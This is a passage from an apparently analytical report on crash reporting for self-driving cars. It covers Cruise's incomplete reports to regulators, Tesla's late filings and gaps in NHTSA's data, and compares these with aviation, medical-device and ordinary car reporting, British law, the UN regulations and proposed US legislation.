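The DMV said it had seen only part of the video and had learned about the dragging from another agency. Quinn Emanuel thought Cruise had probably played the full video, or tried to, but that connection problems may have disrupted playback. The firm could not determine from its forensic review which video the DMV saw, and it did not interview any regulators.

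#### The written reports

Cruise's first written report to NHTSA didn't mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian, though the agency's form asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". The paralegal assigned to draft Cruise's reports said he didn't know about the dragging when he filed the first one that afternoon. Colleagues had changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" in his draft, but nobody discussed adding the dragging.

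About a week later, the paralegal had to file an update. He asked colleagues whether there was any news about the incident, particularly about the woman. One said no, meaning only that there was no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought this meant there was no news at all and filed the same narrative again, without a lawyer's review. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on November 3, after GM had urged it to be more complete. By then, the DMV had suspended Cruise's permits.

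Cruise sent the DMV no written description of the crash because the car was operating under a deployment permit, which exempted it from the state's reporting rule at the time.

#### Was it deliberate?

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It did not find proof that anyone at Cruise had set out to mislead regulators. But the firm's clients were Cruise and GM. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that the report covers Cruise's internal discussions at length and omits GM's.

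In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. This admission should count for more than the law firm's earlier conclusion. But Cruise showed the dragging to the police and sent NHTSA the full video on the first day, which a company trying to cover it up would hardly have done. Cruise may have been willing to let regulators find out about the dragging for themselves but reluctant to describe it in writing.

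#### The penalties

Cruise paid three penalties:

- **NHTSA:** $1.5 million, under a consent order of September 2024.
- **Justice Department:** a $500,000 criminal fine. Prosecutors agreed to defer the case for three years if Cruise set up a safety compliance program and reported on it annually.
- **CPUC:** $112,500, which was $7,500 for each of the 15 days Cruise had withheld information, according to Claims Journal (2024). This was the most the commission could impose. It rejected calls for an independent investigation.

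These add up to about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of what Cruise paid the injured woman. Losing its California permits hurt the company far more.

Cruise also reviewed everything it had filed under the General Order, found that four more reports lacked details about what its driving system had done, and added them, according to the federal settlement, NHTSA's *Consent Order*. All four were low-speed crashes without severe injuries, so the omissions may not have mattered much. But there is no sign that anyone had noticed them before a crash that badly injured a pedestrian led to the review. Other companies' reports may have similar omissions.

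### Tesla's late reports

The inquiry into Tesla's late crash reports began on August 19, 2025, according to NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025). The order required Tesla to file most of these reports within one or five days of learning about a crash, but Tesla filed them several months or more after the crashes. It sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis (NHTSA, 2025). Tesla blamed the delays on a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

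In September, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of 123 reports, equal to about 6% of the 2,030 Level 2 reports Tesla had filed by that spring. It asked when Tesla had first received notice of each crash. Those dates matter because the reporting deadline runs from notice. If a faulty part in the car never sent the data, Tesla may not have broken the rule. If the data reached Tesla's servers but the company's search tools missed it, Tesla probably had notice, because the order counts information in any form.

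At $27,874 a day, a report filed 90 days late could cost Tesla about $2.5 million in fines. If all 123 reports were that late, the total would exceed the $139 million cap.

NHTSA also wanted to know whether Tesla had failed to report some crashes altogether. It had received allegations that customers had told Tesla about crashes with its driver-assistance systems on, and that Tesla might not have reported them.

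Tesla's answers were due on November 6, 2025. NHTSA sent a further letter on October 10 but doesn't appear to have published any finding or penalty by December 2026, so it isn't clear whether Tesla's explanation is true or whether more crashes are missing.

Late reports distort the statistics less in the long run than missing ones, because the public files record the month of the crash as well as the date Tesla reported it. Somebody studying the data a year later would find these crashes under the right month. But until the reports arrived, an investigator looking for a new fault would have seen too few crashes.

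### Crashes without mileage

NHTSA's published crash reports don't include how many miles each fleet drove. Suppose two robotaxi fleets each report 20 crashes in a year, but Fleet A drove 2 million miles and Fleet B drove 20 million. Fleet A had ten crashes per million miles and Fleet B had one, but they look equally safe in NHTSA's files.

Crash counts can't be compared fairly without the number of miles driven. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 self-driving car crashes in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the California State Assembly. This doesn't mean California's robotaxis are more dangerous, because far more testing happens there. The federal files also don't show how many miles Tesla's robotaxis drove, so no one can tell from them whether 17 crashes in about nine months is a high rate. The rate would be 17 crashes per million miles if the fleet drove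 1 million miles in that time, but 68 if it drove 250,000.

A fair comparison of crash rates needs more than each fleet's total mileage. If Fleet A worked in a crowded city center and Fleet B mostly on quiet suburban roads, the roads might explain much of the difference. The miles should be broken down by place and by whether a human was supervising.

NHTSA has collected mileage data from one company. Its settlement with Cruise required the company to report every 90 days how many cars it ran and how many miles they drove in each zip code, separating miles with and without a human operator. The agency clearly thought these figures were useful for supervising a company it distrusted, but in 2026 it refused to add mileage to the General Order.

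Waymo's voluntary mileage data lets researchers calculate its crash rate, see whether the rate changes as the fleet grows, and compare it with the rate for human drivers. IIHS made that comparison and concluded that Waymo's cars crash less often than people do. But companies with poor crash rates have the least reason to publish their mileage, and Waymo could stop publishing at any time. California now requires mileage from companies with either kind of permit, and the AV Safety Data Act, a bill in Congress, would address the lack of mileage data nationally.

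### Crashes that companies don't detect

For Level 2 cars, even the number of reported crashes is unreliable. Suppose two carmakers' driver-assistance systems are each on in 100 reportable crashes a year. The first company's cars transmit crash data automatically, and it reports 95 of the crashes. The second relies on customers, and only 20 mention that the system was on. The second company appears almost five times safer, although both had the same number of crashes.

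Dividing crash counts by miles driven would not fix this. If both companies' customers drove the same distance, the first company's crash rate would still be almost five times as high as the second's. Publishing such rates could make the problem worse, because they would look more scientific than the raw counts.

NHTSA warns that its data "should not be assumed to be statistically representative of all crashes". A company can look less safe because it detects more of its crashes. If Ford started collecting crash data from cars with BlueCruise, its Level 2 system, it would have to report more crashes and might look less safe than a competitor that had not started collecting such data.

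The problem is smaller for robotaxis, because their operators normally know about a crash soon after it happens. This makes comparisons between robotaxi companies more reliable than comparisons between carmakers, at least when the mileage is available.

### Errors in the files

Anyone counting crashes also needs to remove duplicates from the published data, because a company may file several versions of a report, and two companies may report the same crash. NHTSA adds a code that links reports of the same crash, but the code may be missing or wrong if a company entered the vehicle's identification number incorrectly.

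Some companies have recorded Level 2 systems as automated driving systems, or the other way round. NHTSA says it is working with them to correct this. Its charts leave out reports in which the company gave the system type as "Unknown, see Narrative". If the company has also redacted the narrative, a reader may have no way of finding out the type.

The most useful outside check comes from IIHS, which discarded a quarter of the records it examined for its 2026 study of Level 4 vehicles. This screening can catch records that don't belong in the file but not plausible reports that omit a fact, and it would probably have missed the omission in Cruise's first report. Finding these omissions requires comparing the report with the car's video and data, which NHTSA can demand from a company but researchers usually can't.

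### Requests, conduct and agency design

The gaps in the published reports come more from companies' conduct and NHTSA's own choices than from companies' requests. Redaction is the exception, because NHTSA withholds a narrative only if a company asks. Cruise's omissions broke a rule that was already clear, so better wording would not have prevented them. NHTSA could fix much of the mileage and detection problems by changing its reporting order, even if companies objected.

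| Gap | Documented company requests | Company conduct | Agency design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret narratives | Companies file a confidentiality claim for each redaction | Tesla redacted all its robotaxi narratives until May 2026 | The order lets a company claim the whole narrative |
| Late or incomplete reports | None | Cruise omitted the dragging, and Tesla filed many reports months after the crashes | NHTSA has refused to require independent verification |
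| No mileage | None | Waymo publishes its mileage, but IIHS found that its competitors did not | NHTSA left mileage off the form and has refused to add it |
| Undetected crashes | Companies asked for a narrower definition of "notice", which NHTSA refused | Ford did not set up its cars to send crash data | The order doesn't require companies to look for crashes |

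## How do other technologies and other countries handle accident reports?

Robotaxi companies write their own crash reports, and NHTSA rarely has an independent account to compare them with. After a plane crash, a separate agency sends its own investigators. Like robotaxi companies, makers of medical devices and ordinary cars mostly report on themselves, and both industries have a longer record of secrecy and missing reports. Britain and the United Nations have also been writing reporting rules for automated vehicles, and carmakers have been closely involved in the UN's work.

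### Aviation

In the United States, an aircraft's operator must notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately after an accident. An accident means that someone died or was seriously injured, or that the aircraft was substantially damaged. The operator must send a written report within ten days and preserve the wreckage and recordings until investigators take over.

Operators must also notify the board of some events that don't involve a collision. For example, an airline must report when one of its planes lands on a taxiway, or when a pilot has to follow an automatic collision warning to avoid another aircraft. The closest robotaxi equivalent may be driving into a closed freeway lane. Waymo's cars did this in California in November 2026, and no routine duty clearly required the company to report it.

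#### The National Transportation Safety Board

The NTSB investigates accidents but doesn't regulate anyone. Congress separated it from the Department of Transportation in 1975 so that it could criticize the department's agencies, including the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft. The president nominates the board's five members, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The board publishes its findings on probable cause, along with most of the evidence behind them. It can recommend changes, but the FAA can refuse to make them.

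Manufacturers take part in these investigations. Boeing's engineers may help examine a wrecked Boeing because they know the aircraft best, but the board excludes lawyers and insurers and decides the cause itself. It can also remove a company that breaks its rules. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, after Tesla released information about the crash without permission.

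The NTSB must investigate civil aviation accidents, but it chooses which road crashes to investigate. It investigated the 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and the two fatal BlueCruise crashes that Ford was slow to learn about. It does not investigate most robotaxi crashes.

#### NASA's confidential reports

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can also report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the FAA funds and NASA runs. NASA's role was important because when the FAA tried running a scheme itself in 1975, pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which discusses incident reporting as a model for AI, credits the confidential scheme to the NTSB rather than NASA.

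The system grew out of a crash near Washington in December 1974, when a TWA airliner descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

A pilot who files a report gets a dated receipt, and NASA removes details that would identify the pilot. The FAA can't use the report for enforcement unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and files within ten days, the FAA normally won't impose a fine or suspension, though it can still record the violation. NASA has received about two million reports, and anyone can search the anonymized ones it publishes.

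Robotaxi staff have no confidential reporting channel like the one for pilots. More than 100 Cruise employees knew that their car had dragged a pedestrian before the company met regulators. Such a channel might have let one of them describe it without having to challenge a manager. But the incentive that works for pilots would not carry over directly, because software engineers have no license for a regulator to suspend. A scheme for robotaxi staff would need to protect their jobs instead.

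#### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019. In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

Boeing originally designed the MCAS software for unusual high-speed maneuvers. In 2016, it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the plane's horizontal tail about four times as far. Boeing did not properly explain the change to the FAA group that decided what training pilots needed. A senior Boeing pilot also asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and the agency agreed. Boeing had a strong commercial reason to avoid expensive simulator training, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million a plane if the MAX required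 it.

Boeing employees whom the FAA had authorized to act on its behalf did much of the certification work. In a 2016 internal survey, which a House committee later published, 39% of respondents said they had experienced undue pressure.

Accident reporting couldn't have prevented any of this, because Boeing's influence came before the aircraft carried any passengers. After the first crash, the reporting worked fairly well. Indonesian investigators, with help from the NTSB, published a preliminary report within a month. By December 2018, the FAA had estimated that the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime unless Boeing fixed the software. The agency let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash happened three months later.

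Even a strong reporting system depends on what people write down, and there was one serious lapse in this case. The Lion Air plane had suffered the same fault the night before, and the crew had managed to land it. Their entry in the maintenance log left out important symptoms, including a stall warning that had gone on for most of the flight, and mechanics cleared the plane to fly again.

It is less clear whether Boeing had captured the FAA. In 2021, the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the agency, and Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the training group. A regulator that is misled into approving something has made a mistake, which is different from serving the company's interests. The FAA's delegation of certification work to manufacturers is better evidence of capture. The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had pushed for a 2018 law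 that made it harder for the FAA to take that work back. But the FAA had certified the MAX in March 2017, so the law can't explain the approval.

A robotaxi company has no federal approval to influence in this way, because NHTSA doesn't certify cars before they go on sale.

### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused. They must also report a malfunction if it would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. A company normally has 30 days from learning of the event to report it, or five working days if it has to act quickly to prevent serious harm. Hospitals must report deaths to the FDA separately.

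Malfunction reporting goes further than NHTSA's General Order, which covers only crashes. If a heart pump's alarm fails while a nurse is watching, the manufacturer may have to report the failure even though the patient was unharmed. If a robotaxi fails to detect a cyclist who swerves away in time, its operator doesn't have to report it to NHTSA. The FDA also receives reports from hospitals, at least for deaths, so it has a source besides manufacturers.

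The FDA puts these reports in a public database called MAUDE, which doctors, patients and lawyers use to look for dangerous products. Millions of reports were missing from the database for about 20 years.

#### Alternative summary reporting

In 1997, the FDA began letting some manufacturers report well-known problems in bulk. A company could send a quarterly spreadsheet with one line per event instead of a separate report for each one. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting, and it didn't put the spreadsheets in MAUDE.

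The reasoning was sensible, because if the FDA already knew that a certain implant sometimes failed to bond with the bone, it would learn very little from the ten-thousandth report of this. Companies applied for exemptions from ordinary reporting, and the FDA granted them for about 100 kinds of device. Companies generally still had to report deaths individually.

Kaiser Health News revealed in March 2019 that companies had filed at least 1.1 million reports through the program since 2016. Robert Califf, who had led the FDA in 2016, said he had never heard of the program.

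In 2016, for example, the public database, MAUDE, received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers, which surgeons use to close wounds and seal blood vessels. Nearly 10,000 malfunction reports went into the hidden database, so a surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have seen less than 1% of the reports.

The FDA ended the program in June 2019 and released about 5.7 million reports going back to 1999. More than two million of them concerned dental implants. The agency later imposed stricter requirements on surgical staplers.

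Manufacturers had to request the exemptions, and they benefited by doing less paperwork and avoiding bad publicity. But the FDA also wanted to spend less time on repetitive reports, and there is little public evidence that companies pressed it to create the program or keep the data hidden. This is an incomplete case of weakening capture by Carpenter and Moss's definition, because the public clearly lost out but it is unclear how far industry caused that loss.

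NHTSA's decision in 2025 to stop collecting reports of some minor crashes is a close parallel. Both the FDA and NHTSA thought that repetitive reports wasted their time. But the FDA still received its data and could publish it in 2019, whereas NHTSA will never have the reports it stopped collecting.

The FDA has since found a better compromise. Under a program it introduced in 2018, manufacturers can still summarize many malfunctions each quarter, but the summaries go into MAUDE. Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries individually. The program is similar to the short form for minor crashes that IIHS suggested to NHTSA in 2026, which NHTSA did not adopt.

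### Ordinary cars

Congress created the main reporting system for ordinary cars after the tread on Firestone tires kept peeling off, often on Ford Explorers, which then rolled over. NHTSA eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths. Firestone recalled millions of the tires in August 2000. In 1998, an analyst at the insurer State Farm had already told NHTSA about 21 tread failures. Ford had begun replacing tires in Saudi Arabia in 1999 without telling the agency, because the law did not clearly require it to report action taken abroad.

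The TREAD Act became law in November 2000, less than three months after the recall. It made manufacturers report foreign recalls and told NHTSA to set up early warning reports. It also created a criminal penalty of up to 15 years in prison for misleading the agency about defects that cause death or serious injury. People who correct a false report within a reasonable time can escape that penalty.

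Every quarter, larger manufacturers send NHTSA a list of the claims they have received alleging that their vehicles caused a death or injury. They also give totals for property damage claims, customer complaints, warranty repairs and reports from dealers and engineers, sorted by the part involved. NHTSA looks for unusual clusters, such as a sudden rise in complaints about one model's steering.

#### The fight over confidentiality

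Companies and consumer groups fought for years over how much of this information the public could see. In 2003, NHTSA decided to keep customer complaints, warranty claims and reports from the field confidential. Companies had argued that rivals could use these records to learn about the quality and cost of their products. The consumer group Public Citizen sued over the decision.

The tire makers' association joined the case and asked for more secrecy than NHTSA had offered, arguing that the TREAD Act barred the agency from releasing any early warning data. In 2006, a federal judge rejected that argument but threw out NHTSA's confidentiality decision because the agency hadn't given the public a proper chance to comment on it. NHTSA then asked for comments and adopted much the same policy in 2007. An appeals court confirmed in 2008 that the Act did not make all the data secret.

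The public can see claims about deaths, injuries and property damage, but not most of the complaints and repairs that tend to come before them. The companies got most of what they wanted. Their argument was more reasonable than Tesla's case for hiding crash narratives, since a competitor can learn a good deal about a company's costs from a full record of its warranty repairs.

#### Missed reports

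Early warning reports also depend on companies' honesty and competence. In January 2015, Honda agreed to pay $70 million after failing to report 1,729 claims of death or injury over 11 years, along with other information. Honda blamed mistakes in entering and coding data. NHTSA did not notice the missing reports soon enough, even though Honda, one of the world's largest carmakers, was reporting far fewer claims than its rivals. Tesla gave a similar explanation for its late crash reports in 2025.

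Federal law bars carmakers, suppliers and dealers from punishing employees who report safety defects. It also allows rewards for information that leads to large penalties, and in 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to a former Hyundai engineer. This is closer to what a robotaxi employee would need than the aviation scheme is, though the employee gets a reward only if the agency fines someone.

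#### Why they cannot replace the General Order

Carmakers have suggested replacing Level 2 crash reports with early warning reports. In 2026, NHTSA gave several reasons why early warning reports would not work for either Level 2 systems or robotaxis.

Most importantly, a manufacturer reports a crash only if somebody makes a claim against it or alleges a defect. Suppose a driver using a Level 2 system dies after hitting a tree, and her family assumes she fell asleep. If they never contact the manufacturer, the crash may never be reported. The General Order, by contrast, covers the crash as soon as the manufacturer hears about it and has reason to think the system was on, even if nobody blames the car.

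The reports also don't identify which vehicles have these systems. Small manufacturers don't have to report injuries, and a robotaxi operator that buys its cars from another company usually doesn't have to report anything. Companies have 60 days after the end of each quarter to file, so a claim received on January 2 might not reach NHTSA until the end of May, which is too late to send a team to examine the car.

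NHTSA is right that it needs to hear about each robotaxi crash. Early warning reports can reveal that a steering part is failing across hundreds of thousands of cars, because that many cars produce a lot of complaints. But a fleet of 300 robotaxis might crash only a few times before its operator changes the software.

### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain passed its Automated Vehicles Act in May 2024. Under the Act, the government must authorize a car before it can drive itself on British roads, and a company must take responsibility for how it drives. The car must drive at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Operators of cars with no responsible person inside also need a license.

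The Act gives the government power to make these companies collect and share safety information, and to demand answers about particular incidents. It leaves the list of reportable events and the deadlines to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027, so nobody can yet compare its reporting threshold with NHTSA's.

The Act is much more specific about lying. A company commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds information it must provide. It has a defense if it took reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. Each company must also nominate a person to be responsible for its information, and that person can be prosecuted too. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or 14 years for an aggravated offense, in which someone dies or is seriously injured in a way connected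 to the false or missing information.

Under a law like this, Cruise's first written report could have exposed the company and its nominated person to prosecution. The aggravated offense would probably not have applied, because the pedestrian was injured before the report. That offense would better fit a case where a company hid a fault that later killed somebody.

Britain is also creating inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles and reduce future risks, without assigning blame. Their role resembles the NTSB's, but the transport secretary appoints them, so they will be less independent of the department that authorizes the vehicles. The Act also allows the government to require reports from police forces and local authorities. In California, by contrast, the DMV relies on a company to forward the notice that a police officer has written about the company's car.

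The legislation followed a review of more than three years by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart, which advise on law reform and are independent of government. They held three public consultations, and carmakers, technology companies, insurers, safety groups and others responded. Companies could make their case, but the commissions wrote the recommendations, whereas in Nevada in 2011 Google helped draft the rules.

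### The UN's rule for driver assistance

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts a forum where governments, including many from outside Europe, agree on vehicle standards. UNECE Regulation 171 covers Level 2 driver assistance. It took effect on September 30, 2024, according to CLEPA, the European parts suppliers' association. The regulation does not bind the United States.

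The original text published by UNECE requires a manufacturer to notify the authority that approved the car "as soon as practical" after a collision that injured somebody badly enough to need medical assistance, or that set off an air bag or similar protection. The duty applies if the system was on during the crash or in the five seconds before it.

American carmakers cited this window when they asked NHTSA to replace its 30 seconds with five, but the two rules start counting at different points. NHTSA counts from when the system was last engaged, while the UN counts from when it switches off altogether. Under the UN's definitions, a system is still on when it is in stand-by, ready to help but not steering or braking. If a driver brakes 20 seconds before hitting a cyclist and the system drops into stand-by, the UN rule still seems to cover the crash. Putting five seconds into the General Order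 would therefore probably create a narrower rule than the UN's.

The UN rule also requires mileage reports, which NHTSA has refused to collect and which the American carmakers did not request when they asked for the UN's window. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report how many vehicles have the system and how far they drove with it active and in stand-by. It must also report the number of serious crashes it knows about and how often the system switched itself off because it failed or reached its limits. An approval authority can use these figures to calculate a crash rate.

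In other respects, the UN rule is weaker. Its deadline, "as soon as practical", is hard to enforce because a company can always say that an earlier report wasn't practical. Like the General Order, it covers only crashes the manufacturer learns of. After the first notice, the manufacturer itself investigates whether its system played a part.

The reporting rules also don't require anyone to publish the results. If a car needs a fix, the approval authority must tell its counterparts in other countries, so officials in Germany and Japan may learn about a fault without drivers in either country hearing of it. A later amendment gave guidance on sharing incident information through a common database, and 41 governments voted for it with none against, according to *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks these negotiations.

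### The UN's newer rules for automated driving

In June 2026, the UN forum approved its first global rules for fully automated driving. The same requirements come in two forms, because the countries involved belong to two different treaties:

- **UN Regulation 185** comes under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognize each other's vehicle approvals. More than half of its 62 members took part in the vote and supported the rule unanimously, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.
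- **Global Technical Regulation 26** comes under a 1998 agreement that does not include mutual recognition. The United States, China and Canada were among the 13 countries that voted for it.

Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UN News expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote, but the treaty's procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) formally notified member countries of the regulation on July 30. It will take effect six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them (at least thirteen) object. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote.

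The rules are different for the United States, which belongs to the 1998 agreement. Members must start their own process for adopting a new global regulation, but they can decide not to adopt it if they explain why, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The June vote therefore gave American robotaxi companies no new reporting duties. NHTSA has since started updating its voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on reporting, and is taking comments until July 2027.

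#### What manufacturers will have to report

Both versions require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use and record safety data. Manufacturers must also report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. The European Union already had its own rules for fully automated vehicles, under which manufacturers report on the vehicles' performance to the approval authorities, according to the European Commission.

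Negotiators began proposing changes to the reporting terms before Regulation 185 took effect. In October 2026, Britain said the definition of a critical occurrence was logically inconsistent and some reporting templates were missing rows, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The European Commission wanted measurable criteria for deciding which events count, including how sharply a vehicle's speed changes in a crash. It also proposed rules on the confidentiality of shared data.

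These details matter, because a loose definition would make manufacturers' figures as hard to compare as California's disengagement reports were.

The Commission also tested whether data from ordinary driving can give warning of a crash. Using an existing collection of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, it checked whether simple measurements could distinguish the crashes from normal driving. The distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.883 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The time left before a collision if nobody changed course scored 0.832.

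That is promising for reporting near misses, because a computer could pick them out without an engineer judging each one. But separating crashes from normal driving is a fairly easy test. A useful reporting rule would have to pick out the few dangerous moments in millions of miles of driving without sending regulators too many false alarms.

### Carmakers' role in UN drafting groups

Only governments vote in the UN forum, but industry groups (including carmakers' associations), safety groups and other organizations can attend and contribute. The forum tries to reach consensus, and an objection from a single government generally delays a proposal, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Vehicle Regulations*.

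Most of the detailed work happens earlier, in smaller groups, and industry associations often supply these groups' secretaries. A secretary usually prepares the agendas and minutes and looks after the draft text. The following examples all concern automated driving or crash data:

- The secretary of the group writing requirements for automated driving came from the American Automotive Policy Council, which represented Detroit's carmakers, according to Chen (2021).
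- OICA, the international carmakers' association, provided the secretary for the group on crash data recorders, as Doherty (2021), in *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD*, shows.
- In October 2026, OICA became joint secretary of a new workshop on putting Regulation 185 into practice. The other is an association of German testing and inspection companies, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

A Tesla employee helped run the task force that drafted Regulation 171, which sets rules for systems like Tesla's, including what manufacturers must report when cars using them crash. *Introduction of the Draft UN Regulation on Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS)* (Bocharov and Van Impe, 2024) lists Marc Van Impe as the task force's secretary and gives his organization as AVERE, a European association that promotes electric vehicles. He was also Tesla's policy lead for vehicle automation at the time, according to Teslarati's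 *Former Tesla executive warns of delays to European ADAS regulations*.

The arrangement gave Tesla early knowledge of the drafts and regular contact with the officials writing them. It doesn't show that Van Impe or Tesla chose the five-second window, and no public record makes clear who did. The task force's chairman came from a Russian research institute, and governments had to approve the result.

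Safety groups did object to industry's influence on other parts of the regulation. In *Car industry piling on the pressure for weak assisted driving system safety* (June 2023), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, accused carmakers of pressing for weak rules on automatic lane changes. The original regulation left the section on car-initiated lane changes blank. But ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (January 2026) reported that delegates had endorsed a version allowing features the UN had previously restricted, so carmakers seem to have eventually got some of what they wanted.

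The council also takes part in drafting. In October 2026, it joined Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway in proposing stricter rules for handing control back to a human. But attending meetings around the world is expensive, and a carmaker can afford it more easily than a charity can. A carmaker also has an ongoing advantage if one of its employees is a group's secretary. The UN could reduce the problem by using its own staff as secretaries, but it would need funding for them.

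### How far do the comparisons go?

Aviation's system would be hard to copy for ordinary cars because there are too many crashes to investigate each one like a plane crash. The NTSB deals with roughly 1,200 civil aviation accidents in the United States each year, most involving small planes, while police record about six million road crashes.

Independent investigation is more realistic for robotaxis. Companies reported fewer than 1,000 self-driving car crashes in the year to June 2026, and most were minor. An independent body could probably handle the caseload if it investigated only crashes that caused a death or serious injury, plus a few alarming near misses. That may change if fleets grow as quickly as companies plan. Spending more on each investigation is also justified in aviation, because a plane crash can kill hundreds of people.

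The FDA receives more than two million medical device reports a year, so it has a much better reason than NHTSA to accept summaries. NHTSA expects fewer than 10,000 crash reports a year, few enough for its analysts to at least skim them all.

Who investigates also affects how detailed a company's report needs to be. An airline's first notice can be brief because the NTSB will collect its own evidence. But a robotaxi company's narrative may be the only account anyone outside the company ever sees, so outsiders may never learn what it omits.

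| System | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who investigates | What the public sees | Protection for people who report | Industry's part in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA's General Order | Certain crashes, with the system on within 30 seconds | Five days, or monthly for lesser crashes | The company reports, and NHTSA may investigate | Most fields, but companies can claim the narrative is confidential | None in the order itself | Companies asked for several of the 2025 changes |
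| US aviation accidents | Death, serious injury, substantial damage or certain near misses | Immediately | The NTSB, with help from manufacturers | Findings and most evidence | Courts can't use the board's findings in damages claims | Unclear for accident reports; Boeing influenced certification |
| NASA's aviation reports | Any safety concern | Voluntary, but within ten days for protection from penalties | NASA analyzes reports but doesn't investigate accidents | Anonymized reports | Strong, except for accidents and crimes | Pilots' distrust of the FAA led to NASA's role |
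| US medical devices | Death, serious injury or a dangerous malfunction | 30 days, or five working days if urgent | The manufacturer, with FDA follow-up | A public database, with millions of reports missing until 2019 | A report doesn't count as an admission of fault | Companies applied for exemptions |
| US early warning reports | Claims of death or injury, plus totals of complaints and repairs | 60 days after each quarter | NHTSA looks for patterns | Death, injury and property damage claims | A ban on retaliation, and possible rewards | Companies argued for confidentiality, and tire makers for total secrecy |
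| Britain's 2024 Act | Left to regulations | Left to regulations | Government-appointed inspectors | Inspectors' reports | Inspectors don't assign blame | Companies responded to independent law reformers |
| UN Regulation 171 | Injury needing medical help, or an air bag, with the system on within five seconds | As soon as practical, plus a yearly report | The manufacturer, overseen by the approval authority | No duty to publish | None in the reporting rules | A Tesla employee was the drafting group's secretary |
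| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Critical and significant occurrences | Short-term and periodic reports | The manufacturer monitors and reports to the authority | Still under discussion | Unclear | Carmakers helped draft it and jointly run the workshop on applying it |

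## What laws have been proposed to standardise reporting?

American robotaxi companies report crashes to NHTSA under an order that expires in April 2028, and in California they also report to two state agencies. Members of Congress have proposed two bills to make reporting more uniform. The SELF DRIVE Act would create a national database of serious crashes and stop states from requiring their own reports of those crashes. The AV Safety Data Act would require companies to tell NHTSA how far their cars drive and when the cars stop unexpectedly. NHTSA also plans to turn its order into a permanent regulation.

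### The SELF DRIVE Act

Representatives Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, and Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act in January 2026. It would be the first federal statute devoted to the safety of self-driving vehicles, according to the law firm Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The 2017 and 2021 bills of the same name both failed, the first in the Senate after the House had passed it.

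Latta introduced the new bill, H.R. 7390, on February 5. A House subcommittee approved it 12 to 11, and Dingell has withdrawn her support.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) would require a manufacturer to prepare a safety case before selling a self-driving vehicle. NHTSA could ask to see the safety case but would not have to approve it. In return, states could not ban the sale of a vehicle that had one.

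The bill would also replace the General Order, for self-driving vehicles, with a National Automated Vehicle Safety Data Repository. A manufacturer would have to report a crash on a public road if its automated driving system (ADS) was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, and if the crash involved any of the following:

- a death
- an injury that sent someone from the scene to a hospital
- an air bag deployment
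- a vehicle striking a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user
- a vehicle being towed

The report would have to give the time and place, the vehicles involved, any injuries, whether a vulnerable road user was involved, whether a local authority investigated, and a summary of what happened. It would also have to state whether the vehicle was operating under a federal exemption for testing.

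#### Does it require less than the current order?

The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, says the bill requires less than the General Order does now. The table compares the two for self-driving vehicles.

| Term | General Order | SELF DRIVE Act | Which requires more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Manufacturers and operators that NHTSA has named | All manufacturers of these systems and vehicles | Depends on the company |
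| Serious crashes | Death, trip to hospital, air bag, tow-away or struck vulnerable road user | Nearly the same | About equal |
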